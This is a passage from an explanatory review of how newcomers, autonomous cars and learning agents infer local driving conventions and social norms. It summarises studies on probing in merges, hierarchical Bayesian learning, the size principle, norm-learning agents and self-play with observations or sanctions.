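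Traffic can also leave no room for a probe. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) reports that its planner completed 96% of simulated merges, in about 2 seconds on average. Some of the failures happened in dense, very fast traffic, where the car could not make a meaningful probe and sometimes misjudged aggressive drivers and crashed. A newcomer is also least able to wait for a large gap in such traffic.

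### One driver's style or the local convention

*An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows a full cycle of probing, refusal and revision. A simulated automated car on a slip road had to join a line of five cars. Its planner treated each encounter as a game in which the automated car could yield or merge and the other car could yield or accelerate.

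In an evolutionary game, players do not work out the best strategy at once. They gradually shift towards whatever is doing better. If *p* is the probability that the automated car yields, it changes according to:

d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*E*_yield − *E*_merge)

*E*_yield and *E*_merge are the expected payoffs of the two choices. The other driver's strategy follows a similar equation. The planner searches for a pair of strategies that no longer change and that return to the same values after a small disturbance.

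The other driver's payoff depends on a style weight between 0 and 1, which measures how much they value saving time over a comfortable ride. The car starts with the whole range and uses the midpoint as its estimate. It raises the lower end of the range if the driver speeds up when the game predicted yielding, and lowers the upper end if the driver doesn't speed up when the game predicted acceleration.

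In the first scenario, the automated car accelerated after about 2 seconds to test the car behind, called MV3. Half a second later, MV3 sped up to refuse the merge. The automated car revised its estimate of MV3's style, gave up on that gap and merged ahead of MV2, a more conservative driver further back. When the researchers made MV3 conservative, the automated car merged ahead of it. When they made all five drivers aggressive, the automated car kept slowing down until it joined the road. It had no collisions in 100 runs of the first scenario, but neither did one of the three competing planners.

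This method identifies individual drivers' styles, not a local convention. The simulated drivers differed mainly in how closely they followed the car in front, and the researchers assumed that each driver's style never changed. The car also starts with no knowledge of each new driver's style, so refusals from ten drivers in a row would not make it expect the next driver to refuse. To learn a convention, a newcomer would need to use evidence from earlier drivers to predict what later ones will do.

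### How two people settle who goes first

Even a clear refusal may be weak evidence about either the driver or the convention. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) had nine pairs of people drive towards the same merge point. The simulator did the steering, so the participants controlled only their speed. They saw the road from above, could communicate only through their cars' movements, and knew that neither car had the right of way. Both cars first passed through a tunnel at a constant speed, and would have collided if neither driver had changed speed afterwards. Each pair drove 11 combinations of starting position and speed ten times each, for 990 trials in all.

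Ten of the combinations gave the cars different starting positions or speeds. In five of these, the same car went first in every trial that did not end in a collision, whichever pair was driving. In the other five, one car went first in a large majority of trials. The car on course to reach the merge point ahead of the other usually went first. When both cars were on course to arrive at the same time, the faster one tended to go second, because it left the tunnel further back.

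These results give reason not to judge people by who goes first. Researchers who study recorded traffic have labelled drivers "rude" for passing a merging car and "courteous" for slowing down, but in many cases almost anyone in the same position would have done the same. If a through car is so far ahead that its driver would refuse to give way under either convention, the refusal does not change the newcomer's belief about which convention holds.

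A newcomer therefore learns most from encounters in which neither car has a clear advantage. In the experiment, the evenly matched combination produced an almost even split, but drivers took longest to resolve it. It led to 5 collisions in 90 trials, compared with 1 to 4 for each of the other combinations. This suggests that the most informative encounters may also be the riskiest, although there were too few collisions to prove it.

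The drivers chose a level of acceleration, kept to it until something made them reconsider, and then chose another, rather than adjusting their speed continuously. In most trials that ended without a collision, one driver's first move was to speed up and the other's was to slow down. No rule gave either driver priority, although driving 110 merges against the same person may have helped them coordinate.

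*A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023), by the same three researchers, reproduces much of this behaviour. In the model, each driver has a plan and infers the other driver's plan from how the other car is moving. A driver changes plan when the risk of a collision exceeds a personal threshold, and returns to normal driving once the risk has stayed low enough for long enough. The model's drivers collided in 29 of 990 simulated trials, compared with 28 for the human drivers.

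Withdrawing a probe can also cause trouble. In two of the model's simulated trials, one driver accelerated, then changed their mind and braked. The other driver had already started braking in response to the acceleration, so both were slowing down, and the first driver had to stop completely. People also changed plans partway through, though they never came to a complete standstill. A newcomer who edges forward and then retreats risks the same confusion, even if the retreat is physically easy.

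### When the probe changes the reaction

The main flaw of probing is that it changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. At a simulated intersection where neither car had priority, Chakravarty and colleagues' car made small forward moves. The simulated driver took these as a commitment to cross first and yielded. This avoided a deadlock, but it showed how the driver responded to a car that seemed determined to go first, and the driver might have acted differently without the probe.

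Suppose a newcomer edges forward so assertively that other drivers yield with probability 0.9 where the convention is to take turns and 0.7 where through traffic has priority. If the newcomer assumes these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, and initially considers the two conventions equally likely, one yield will make them 73% sure that drivers take turns, when the evidence supports only 56%. After three yields from different drivers, they will be 95% sure instead of 68%. The correct calculation uses the probability of each reaction to this particular manoeuvre, which someone new to the area has little basis for estimating.

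Planners with a fixed model of the driver can't fully solve this problem. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) reports that probing outperformed passive learning in simulation. It suggests dropping the fixed model so that a car could learn how people adapt to it.

People may also react to the way a car moves without knowing it is automated. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) tested an adapted version of Sadigh and colleagues' controller with 20 people in virtual reality. Participants believed they were always merging with another participant, but the other car was automated in half of the trials. Who went first differed only slightly between human and automated partners, and collisions were not significantly more common with the automated car (about 3% of trials,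 against 1%). However, participants spent more time looking at the automated car and generally felt safe less often after merging with it.

Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, and all 13 said this affected their own driving. Five took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead, while seven became more cautious. The study tested the controller as a whole, so it can't show how much of this was due to probing. The results suggest that a car with an unfamiliar driving style can provoke opposite reactions from people who share the same conventions.

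*In the driver's mind* (2024) describes a simulator experiment in which people decided whether to overtake in front of an oncoming car. The researchers found no evidence that people accepted different gaps when they knew the oncoming car was automated. Slowing that car, gently or sharply, had no detectable effect either, so it would have learned nothing by slowing down to see how people reacted. The researchers note that two earlier studies did find people accepting shorter gaps in front of automated cars, but those studies had told participants how the cars would behave. People's expectations about a car's behaviour may therefore matter more than knowing that it is automated.

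A car's own policy can also shape the reactions it receives. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed how 50 people drove at a simulated intersection with three types of automated car. One always yielded, one never did, and one imitated human decisions. When neither car clearly had priority, people accelerated earlier if the automated car always yielded. In another scenario, they accelerated as the car that never yielded crossed ahead of them, apparently because they expected it to clear the intersection quickly. They braked for the other two types. Two automated cars new to an area could therefore draw different conclusions about the same local drivers if their policies differed.

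*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports a similar result from real roads, using data collected by Waymo's automated cars. It compares 706 occasions when someone cut in ahead of the Waymo car with 3,172 when someone cut in ahead of a human driver nearby. The median gap was 7.6 metres ahead of the Waymo car and 9.6 metres ahead of human drivers. The difference remained among cars travelling at similar speeds, although gaps under 5 metres were rarer ahead of the Waymo car.

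Drivers may be exploiting a car they expect to give way, or they may trust it to brake smoothly. In either case, an automated car that learned only from the drivers who cut in ahead of it would conclude that locals leave about 2 metres less room than they usually leave each other. The car could check this conclusion against its sensor records of how other cars merge around it.

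## From a few merges to a rule for other situations

Suppose a newcomer has merged ten times from the same slip road, edging forward confidently each time, and the next driver on the main road gave way seven times. The newcomer might conclude that drivers give way at this slip road, that people take turns wherever lanes join, or that assertive people go first everywhere. All three rules fit these merges, but they imply different behaviour in other situations.

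| Rule | At a roundabout | When two supermarket queues become one |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers give way at this slip road | No guidance | No guidance |
| People take turns wherever lanes join | Alternate with the cars already on it | Alternate, if a queue counts as a lane |
| Assertive people go first everywhere | Edge forward | Step forward |

To choose among them, the newcomer has to work out who follows the rule and which situations it covers.

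### Who follows the rule

An agent learns more about a place from ten drivers' reactions than from ten reactions by the same driver, because drivers have their own habits. Suppose courteous drivers yield 90% of the time and pushy drivers yield 10% of the time. Suppose also that seven in eight drivers are courteous where people take turns, but only one in four where through traffic has priority. A random driver then yields with probability 0.8 in the first kind of place and 0.3 in the second, as in the earlier examples.

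If the ten reactions came from ten strangers, the seven yields and three refusals multiply the odds that people here take turns by (0.8/0.3)⁷ × (0.2/0.7)³, or about 22. A newcomer who started at even odds is now 96% sure that they do.

But perhaps all ten came from one neighbour who commutes at the same hour. Seven yields make it almost certain that the neighbour is courteous. Such drivers are only 3.5 times as common where people take turns, though, so the odds that people here do so rise only to 3.5 to 1, or 78%. More merges in front of this neighbour can't raise the odds any further. Yields from just two strangers would make the newcomer 88% sure.

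The newcomer should also expect different behaviour from different people. After those ten merges, the neighbour has about a 90% chance of yielding, but a stranger has only about a 69% chance. The merging game's threshold is about 85%, so the newcomer can go ahead of the neighbour but should wait for a stranger to show signs of slowing down.

Even babies seem to distinguish one person's habit from a group's. In *Infants' recognition of social conventions*, 8- and 9-month-olds expected a new member of a group to perform an action only if the infants had seen more than one member do it.

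The same reasoning extends from towns to a country. Suppose the newcomer thinks it equally likely that the whole country shares one merging convention and that each town settled on its own at random. After learning that one town takes turns, they should put the chance that the next one does at 75%. After two such towns it is 83%, and after three it is 90%. If they then find a town where through traffic has priority, they can rule out a national convention, and the chance for the next town drops to 50%.

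Statisticians call a model with layers like these hierarchical. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, used one to explain how people come to agree on what words mean. For a partner *k*, their learner updates its beliefs as follows:

P(φ*ₖ*, Θ | *Dₖ*) ∝ P(*Dₖ* | φ*ₖ*) × P(φ*ₖ* | Θ) × P(Θ)

Θ is the community's usage, φ*ₖ* is partner *k*'s own usage, and *Dₖ* is everything that has happened with that partner. P(Θ) is the learner's belief about the community, and P(φ*ₖ* | Θ) reflects how much individuals tend to differ from the community's usage. In traffic, Θ would be the local convention and φ*ₖ* one driver's habits.

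The researchers compared this hierarchical learner with two simpler ones. A complete-pooling learner combines all partners' behaviour and expects the same of everyone. A no-pooling learner starts afresh with each partner. The hierarchical learner pools partially, so its expectations of strangers change a little after one partner's behaviour and much more when several partners behave the same way.

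In the experiment, 92 people worked in pairs within 23 groups of four. One partner described abstract shapes in a chat box so that the other could pick them out, and after 16 rounds everyone changed partners. Descriptions got shorter as each pair settled on names for the shapes, then got longer again when partners changed. A complete-pooling learner would have kept using the short names. But people's first descriptions also got shorter with each new partner, whereas a no-pooling learner would have returned to its original long descriptions every time. People who were not currently working together also came to use more of the same words.

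Some of the shortening could come from practice, since people may get better at describing shapes. But practice doesn't easily explain why different groups settled on different words.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that complete pooling may be good enough for anonymous drivers on a highway. That is reasonable when every driver is new, but complete pooling can be badly wrong if the same few commuters use the road each morning. In the example above, a complete-pooling learner would be 96% sure after ten merges in front of the neighbour, when it should be 78% sure. The merging planner of Liu and colleagues had the opposite fault of not pooling at all.

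### Which situations the rule covers

Wide rules and narrow ones often fit the same examples. One way to choose between them is the size principle, which follows from Bayes' rule if the examples come at random from the cases that the rule covers. For a rule *h* that fits all *n* examples in a set *D*:

P(*D* | *h*) = (1 / size(*h*))ⁿ

Here size(*h*) is the number of cases the rule covers. A narrow rule spreads its probability over fewer cases, so it gives each example a higher probability. This advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates this with a friend who picks a die at random from several with six to ten sides, rolls it 12 times and gets a number below six every time. Every die could produce that run, but it is about 460 times as likely with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one.

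Suppose a town has 100 places where people have to sort out who goes first. At 20 of these, lanes join, and 5 of those 20 are slip roads. The newcomer starts out thinking three rules are equally likely, and sees examples of people taking turns.

| Examples of turn-taking | Only at slip roads | Wherever lanes join | Everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, at a slip road | 77% | 19% | 4% |
| Two, at slip roads | 94% | 6% | 0.2% |
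| Four, at slip roads | 99.6% | 0.4% | Less than 0.01% |
| Three at slip roads, one at a lane closure | 0% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

A single example from outside the narrow rule's scope overturns it, however much support it had before.

The calculation depends heavily on how the newcomer got the examples. Someone whose commute includes one slip road and no other junction would see people taking turns only there, whichever rule was true. The location of the examples is then no evidence for the narrow rule, and a thousand more merges there would not change that. The newcomer with ten merges at one slip road is in this position. They need to try other junctions, and sometimes hang back to find out whether their assertiveness made any difference.

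### What people infer about a rule's scope

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argued in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that the size principle can explain some of the fine distinctions people draw between right and wrong. In some of their experiments, described in the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants saw examples of someone breaking a rule by doing something that caused a certain outcome. Participants extended the rule to other actions and outcomes, but not to people who merely failed to prevent an outcome. To learn that the rule covered omissions too, they had to see omissions among the examples. By the same logic, a newcomer who hears people honk at drivers for closing a gap should conclude that closing gaps is wrong here, but not that drivers must brake to open one.

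In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017), a single example led participants to favour the narrow reading. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn this preference for rules about acts rather than being born with it. Most of the rules people have met forbid acts, so they form an "overhypothesis", a general belief about what rules are like, and expect the next rule to be similar. This is the same hierarchical inference as before, applied to rules instead of drivers.

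Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether people use the size principle to infer whom a rule covers. They showed 480 adults and 120 children an island inhabited by two invented groups. About a third of each group wore, for example, a ribbon. Participants saw four ribbon-wearers from one group, each labelled "This is against the rule", and then judged a ribbon-wearer from the other group. If the rule covered everyone, it would be a suspicious coincidence for all four offenders to come from a small minority, but not for all four to come from a large majority.

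The table shows the share who extended the rule to the other group, alongside the prediction of a Bayesian model with equal prior probabilities for the narrow and wide rules.

| Share of the island in the offenders' group | Model | Adults | Children aged 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Less than 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | Not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

The judgements of adults and of 7- and 8-year-olds changed with group size in the direction the model predicts. Younger children mostly extended the rule to everyone, whatever the group size. All age groups generalised more widely than the model predicts, and Partington and colleagues conclude that people start out expecting rules to be broad.

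A fixed preference for broad rules can't fully explain the adults' answers, though. If the percentages reflect how strongly people believed in each rule, the adults must have started with odds of about 240 to 1 in favour of the broad rule when the offenders' group was 20% of the island, but only about 2 to 1 when it was 80%. Starting odds of 1 to 1 would fit all three figures to within two points if people gave the four examples together only about 60% of the weight the formula gives to one example. When the island had only one group, however, 71% of adults extended the rule to an outsider, so they probably also had some preference for broad rules.

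Learners need a preference like this to generalise at all, because the size principle alone would always favour a rule that covered only the cases already seen, such as taking turns at this slip road on weekday mornings behind a blue van.

Disagreement can show that a rule is local. May describes a child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month, then hears people in films call it a summer month. The child can infer that both are right somewhere. A driver who has merged one way at home and sees people merge another way abroad has similar evidence that merging conventions vary by place. The driver should therefore be slow to assume that either convention applies in a third country.

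Newcomers must also decide what to assume in situations where they have seen no rule. In *Unspoken Rules* (2018), people who learned only prohibitions inferred that everything else was allowed, and people who learned only permissions inferred that everything else was forbidden. Those who learned one of each tended to assume that the rest was allowed, but less so if an action could cause harm. Since honks signal what not to do, a newcomer who learns from them may assume too much is allowed at their first roundabout, though the danger of a crash should make them more careful.

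The size principle takes no account of what a rule is for. *Learning social rules* accepts that the principle makes sense for arbitrary rules, but argues that people can also ask what purpose a rule serves and extend it to cases where it would serve the same purpose. If taking turns keeps two lanes moving, it should work at a lane closure too, even if the newcomer has never seen one. However, purpose is an unreliable guide to conventions because they are partly arbitrary. Giving priority to the main road also keeps traffic moving, so a newcomer can't tell from the purpose alone which rule other drivers follow.

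### An agent that assumes shared norms

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents infer a norm when others seem to act against their own interests. For simplicity, they assume that everyone follows the norm. They define its scope by expressing it as a general rule about kinds of situation. The researchers built the agents for a Markov game, in which several agents act in a shared world, their actions change its state, and each collects its own rewards.

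In this case, the world contains apples, a river and a patch of territory for each agent. An apple is worth 1 point to whoever eats it. Apples grow back more slowly when few other apples are nearby or when the river is dirty. Each agent also has a visible role, such as cleaner or farmer.

A norm can be a prohibition or an obligation. A prohibition names an action and a forbidden result, such as moving onto a square that has apples and belongs to someone else. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. The researchers generated 68 candidate norms, including pointless ones such as never moving while facing east.

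An agent that knows the norms still pursues its own rewards, but subtracts a cost for breaking them. If ν(*h*) is 1 when the agent's behaviour *h* breaks norm ν, and 0 when it complies, the adjusted reward is:

*R*′ = *R* − Σ P(ν | *h*) × *C*(ν) × ν(*h*)

*C*(ν) is how much the agent loses by breaking the norm, and P(ν | *h*) is how sure the agent is of the norm. Working this out for every combination of norms would take too long, so the agents use shortcuts. Some obey any norm they are at least 95% sure of. Others draw a set of norms at random according to their beliefs and obey it for a while. When an obligation comes due, the agent stops collecting apples and plans how to meet it.

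An agent learns by predicting how others would act if a given norm were in force and comparing this with what they actually do. It assumes that they choose each action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to that action's value, so they usually, but not always, do what is best for them.

Suppose an agent can either eat an apple or walk past it. With no norm, eating is worth 1 and walking past is worth 0, so the agent walks past with probability 1/(1 + *e*), or about 27%. A prohibition that lowers the value of eating by 1, as in the experiments, makes the two choices equally good, so the agent walks past 50% of the time. Each untouched apple therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 1.9. Starting from a belief of 5%, as the learners did, ten untouched apples in a row are enough to pass 95%. An eaten apple multiplies the odds by about 0.7, so a few violations weaken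 the belief but do not eliminate it.

In the main experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods took millions. But it also adopted many norms that did not exist. After 75 steps, it had found 25% of the real norms, and 47% of the norms it believed in were real. By the end, it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of those it believed in were real. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, only 6% of the norms the learner believed in by the end were real.

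This is a form of over-imitation, which means copying behaviour that others display but do not require. For example, the learner often concluded that no one may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The river rarely got that dirty because the cleaner kept cleaning it, so the learner hardly ever saw anyone move then. A newcomer could also notice that nobody merges in the first 50 metres of a slip road and infer a rule against it, when the actual reason is that a barrier blocks the way.

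The learner also judged each norm as though it were the only one. If the real rule was to clean the river at 30% dirt, the learner tended to adopt rules for 40% and 50% as well, because the same cleaning was evidence for all three. Comparing whole sets of norms would show that the 30% rule already explained the cleaning, but would take far more computation.

The learner made the opposite error with a duty to pay the cleaner. The farmer had to chase the cleaner around the orchard to hand over apples, and often failed. The learner took these failures as evidence against the duty, and its belief that the duty existed stayed at about 40%. A newcomer who sees drivers fail to let anyone in during a traffic jam could make the same mistake.

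Because the agents store norms as rules rather than habits, they should in principle be able to apply them in an orchard they have never seen. Some neural networks are designed to do something similar by learning the task and the convention in separate parts. The experiments did not test the agents in a new orchard, but *NormGym* (2026) tests whether agents can apply arbitrary norms in new situations.

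### Whether norms last

Norms survive only if newcomers learn them before the experienced members leave. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simulated groups of six agents, replacing each agent that died with a newborn that knew none of the norms. A prohibition on picking apples where few were left survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations tended to die out even when agents lived for 600.

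One reason is that everyone followed the prohibition, while each obligation applied to a single role, so a young cleaner had only one older cleaner to learn from. Every ten steps, the agents also resampled which norms they would obey, and they often abandoned a long task halfway through. Onlookers saw less compliance and believed in the norm less, so they complied less too. The result may be partly due to this design choice rather than a general weakness of obligations.

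Groups could also develop norms when they started with none. Three learners, each with only weak beliefs about which norms existed, tried out norms at random. When one happened to comply with a norm, the others took its behaviour as evidence that the norm existed and became more likely to comply too. Eventually all three agreed on several norms. Many of these, such as staying still when facing east, served no purpose, but the agents kept to them because the researchers had built in a penalty for breaking any norm an agent believed existed.

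None of these experiments included sanctions, which would have given agents a way to discover that nobody minds if they move while facing east.

### When the assumption fails

Assuming that everyone shares the same norms lets a learner combine evidence from many people, but it can badly mislead them if subgroups differ. Suppose half the drivers in a town take turns and yield 80% of the time, while the other half keep their priority and yield 30% of the time. A newcomer believes that the whole town follows one convention or the other. After 100 merges, there is a 70% chance that they will be more than 99% sure of one convention, even though the evidence nearly balances, because a few extra yields or refusals are enough to make that convention seem far more likely.

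The newcomer can avoid this by allowing for groups with different conventions. In *Respect the code*, Hawkins, Liu and Goldberg (2021) added a layer to the hierarchical model to represent communities that the learner cannot observe directly. They argue that speakers expect a new convention to spread within a group but not beyond it. If taxi drivers let each other in, a newcomer in a private car should not count on the same treatment. But dividing drivers into groups leaves less evidence about each group, so it is worthwhile only when the groups differ greatly.

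Norms can also change. In their review of how norms emerge, Hawkins and colleagues write that norms shift gradually as one generation replaces another, and can change rapidly once enough of a person's neighbours have adopted a new behaviour. A learner that weighs all its evidence equally will be slow to notice. Suppose a newcomer has seen 100 merges where through traffic has priority, and then everyone starts taking turns. With typical reactions, the newcomer would need to see about 109 more merges before considering the new convention as likely as the old one.

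Giving recent evidence more weight solves this problem but creates another. In some simulations, the learner in *From partners to populations* gave each observation 80% of the weight of the one after it. A newcomer who did the same would typically change their mind after about four merges. But they would never have more than five merges' worth of evidence, so a short run of unusually rude or generous drivers could change their mind even when nothing else had changed.

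Finally, people may all behave alike because they have the same incentives. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of brushing one's teeth each morning, which may be just a shared habit. An agent that looks for behaviour against self-interest should be able to tell such a habit from a norm, but only if it knows what people want. Suppose the apple-watching learner assumes that everyone values an apple at 1 point, when the others have eaten enough and take only half the apples they pass. Each untouched apple raises its belief in a prohibition by more than each eaten one lowers it. After about 50 apples, it will typically be 95% sure of a norm that does not exist.

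Through drivers might likewise let people in at one slip road only because the road bends sharply there and they are already slowing down. To find out, the newcomer could look for a slip road where giving way delays the through driver, and watch how others react to someone who refuses.

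## Training artificial agents to adopt a group's convention

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner could compare norms because its designers gave it a list of candidates. Designers more often use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and a program gradually adjusts its behaviour towards whatever earned more reward. This takes far too much practice to do on real roads, so engineers usually train such agents in simulation first. The simulation also needs other drivers. In self-play, these are copies of the agent or other agents that are learning alongside it.

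Self-play suits games like Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If training settles on an equilibrium in such a game, no opponent can exploit the resulting strategy. In a coordination game, reaching an equilibrium doesn't ensure that an agent will do well with people outside the simulation, because they may use a different one.

*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) uses a simple traffic game to show that agents trained through self-play can learn a different convention from the group they later join. Ten agents moved around a grid, each seeing only its immediate surroundings. An agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal and then received a new goal. It lost 5 points for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. The researchers ran the training 20 times. In some runs the agents learned to keep left,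 and in others they learned to keep right. Both kinds did well among themselves, but an agent from one kind of run earned less when it joined nine agents from the other. It could not have learned from self-play which convention the others used, because both conventions earn the same reward there.

### Using a few observations to pick the convention

Lerer and Peysakhovich's remedy, observationally augmented self-play, starts with a small record of how the real group behaves. Each entry pairs a situation *s* with the action *a* that a member of the group took in it. Training then tries to maximise the following for each simulated agent *i*:

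*J*ᵢ = E[*R*ᵢ] + λ Σ log πᵢ(*a* | *s*)

E[*R*ᵢ] is the agent's expected reward in self-play, given how the other agents currently behave. The sum runs over the recorded actions for agent *i*'s position in the group, and πᵢ(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent would take the recorded action *a* in state *s*. The weight λ, which is 1 in the experiments, determines how much imitation counts.

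Suppose keep-right agents take a certain turn at one spot on the grid with probability 0.9, and keep-left agents take it with probability 0.1. If the record shows a local taking that turn, the imitation term is about −0.1 for a keep-right agent and −2.3 for a keep-left one. The two conventions earn equal rewards, so even one such observation is enough to make keep-right score higher.

The agent learns through self-play how to drive, including how to get around another car and reach a goal. It can learn almost none of this from a short record of other drivers, which leaves out nearly every situation it will meet. It needs the record only to tell which of the few patterns of behaviour that self-play could settle on is the group's, just as an experienced driver can tell from a glance at a foreign road which side to use.

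In the traffic game, 20 observations, two for each agent, were enough to guide training to the right convention. The newcomer then earned nearly as much as an agent trained with the group from the start. Agents that only imitated the same 20 actions drove badly.

Two other games gave similar results. In one, a speaker had 20 symbols for telling a listener which of three landmarks to approach, which allows at least 6,840 incompatible languages. Speakers could learn the group's language by imitation alone because they only had to match landmarks to symbols. Listeners also had to learn to navigate. They did very poorly with imitation alone, but the combined method worked with relatively few observations.

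In a stag-hunting game, two agents could each collect plants worth 1 point or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned the hunting convention, because hunting earns nothing unless the partner hunts too. Agents whose self-play was augmented with a moderate number of observations of hunters often learned it.

### When observations are sure to help

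Lerer and Peysakhovich also proved a theorem about a simpler learning process. Two players start with arbitrary strategies, which the designer overwrites with the group's observed actions. The players then take turns switching to the best response to each other. The theorem requires that this process always converges, and that when one player's strategy moves closer to a convention, by matching it in more situations, the other's best response also moves closer or stays the same.

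Merging meets the second condition because, if merging drivers start going first at one more slip road, through drivers do best by giving way there too. When both conditions hold, observations never shrink the set of starting strategies that lead to the group's convention, and at least one possible observation enlarges it.

The designer overwrites only the starting strategies because forcing the observed actions throughout training could create a false equilibrium. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. Normally they settle on all A or all B. If training forces one of them to keep choosing A, the other four can settle on B, leaving a mixture that no real group would follow.

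A neural network has no separate entry for each situation that a designer could overwrite, so the experiments added an imitation term instead. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover these experiments. A designer worried about false equilibria can reduce the imitation term's weight, λ, to zero during training, although a fixed λ caused no visible problems in these games.

Observationally augmented self-play trains an agent on how a group's members behave, not on how they react to the agent. The agent learns only before it joins the group, when no other driver can honk at it or close a gap on it. It therefore can't distinguish behavior the group requires from behavior that is merely common. The method also assumes that the group already follows a stable equilibrium, which wouldn't be true of a town where half the drivers take turns and half don't.

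### Learning from public sanctions

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, designed agents that learn from other agents' reactions. Whenever one agent has the chance to sanction another, every agent can see what the scene looked like just beforehand and whether the first agent sanctioned the second. The researchers compare this to a shared database of honks that all cars could read.

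Each agent uses these records to train a classifier, a neural network that looks at a scene and estimates the probability Ψ that a member of the group would sanction the agent in it. The classifier then determines an extra reward:

| | Ψ is at least 0.5 | Ψ is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent sanctions** | +α | −β |
| **The agent does not sanction** | 0 | 0 |

In the main experiments, β was twice α, so an agent lost more by sanctioning against the group's judgement than it gained by sanctioning with it. Agents got no bonus for complying, so they had to learn to comply from the penalties for being sanctioned. An agent sanctioned with a "zap" froze for 25 steps. If it was zapped again soon afterwards, it lost 10 points and was temporarily removed from the game.

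This design can turn a chance difference into a norm. Training gives sanctioned and unsanctioned occasions equal total weight, so an accurate classifier flags any behaviour that draws more sanctions than average, even if sanctions are rare. Suppose agents happen to zap idlers 3% of the time and workers 2% of the time. The classifier flags idling, so every agent can now earn a bonus for zapping idlers and is penalised for zapping workers. The gap widens, and idling stops being worthwhile. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

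The agents played two games that reward both working and agreeing on what to work on. In the first, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Berries of one colour grow faster the more of the field they fill, so everyone gains if the group plants only one colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red as from the other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. All of them would rather eat than plant. In the second game, apples grow faster when one of two kinds of pollution greatly outweighs the other, so agents have to agree on which kind to clean up. An agent's colour shows the work it did last, or is grey if it has recently only eaten.

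The researchers compared these agents with otherwise similar ones that had no classifier, running the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times. With the classifier, the leading berry colour filled more than half the field on average, and agents in both games earned more reward even after deductions for sanctions. They zapped each other about as often as agents without the classifier in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from how they used the zaps.

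In some runs, the group settled on a poor norm, planting blue berries, which no agent preferred. This can happen if agents plant a lot of blue early by chance and zap those who don't plant. The classifier then learns to label planting blue as approved, and sanctions keep everyone planting it. Such norms help when agreeing matters more than what the group agrees on and when the benefits of enforcement outweigh the harms. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in other games their agents might reach only harmful or unfair norms.

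In one variation of the cleaning game, agents could learn only from sanctions they saw themselves, as a newcomer on a real road must. They still did better than agents without a classifier, but not as well as agents with the full record.

The classifier also had to stop learning after 50 million steps. When it kept learning, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that once sanctions have eliminated a behaviour, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops predicting the group's disapproval. But a classifier that has stopped learning can't adapt when a norm changes.

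All the agents in these games learned together from scratch, so none was a newcomer to an established group. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that records of sanctions could help cars adapt to different cities, but they do not test this. They also assume that everyone knows which events are sanctions, whereas a driver who hears a horn has to work out whether it is one. In the games, agents sometimes zapped a rival just to get its berry, so not every zap signalled disapproval.

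### How pointless rules can help

Some norms forbid things that harm no one. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call these "silly rules", meaning rules whose observance has no direct material effect on anyone else. Many dress codes are examples. Keeping to the right is not, even though the choice of side is arbitrary, because a driver who ignores it endangers others. (*Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 arbitrary norms to test language models, which are unlikely to have met them in training.)

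The paper's main example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend hours a day making and repairing arrows, use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm over smoke. On nine foraging trips, they carried 402 arrows and used 9. A robot that learned to make arrows by working out which steps improved them would probably skip the smoke and ignore feather color. But other Awá mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, which suggests that these practices are norms and not just habits.

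Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules show people whether the group still enforces its rules. In their model, members know all the rules but not how many other members are willing to punish violations. Each interaction involves one rule, a potential victim and a bystander. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the bystander is willing to punish and loses 1 point otherwise. Leaving aside the cost of showing that one will punish, staying in the group is therefore worthwhile only if more than half of the members are willing to punish. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses points, but still learns about the bystander's willingness to punish.

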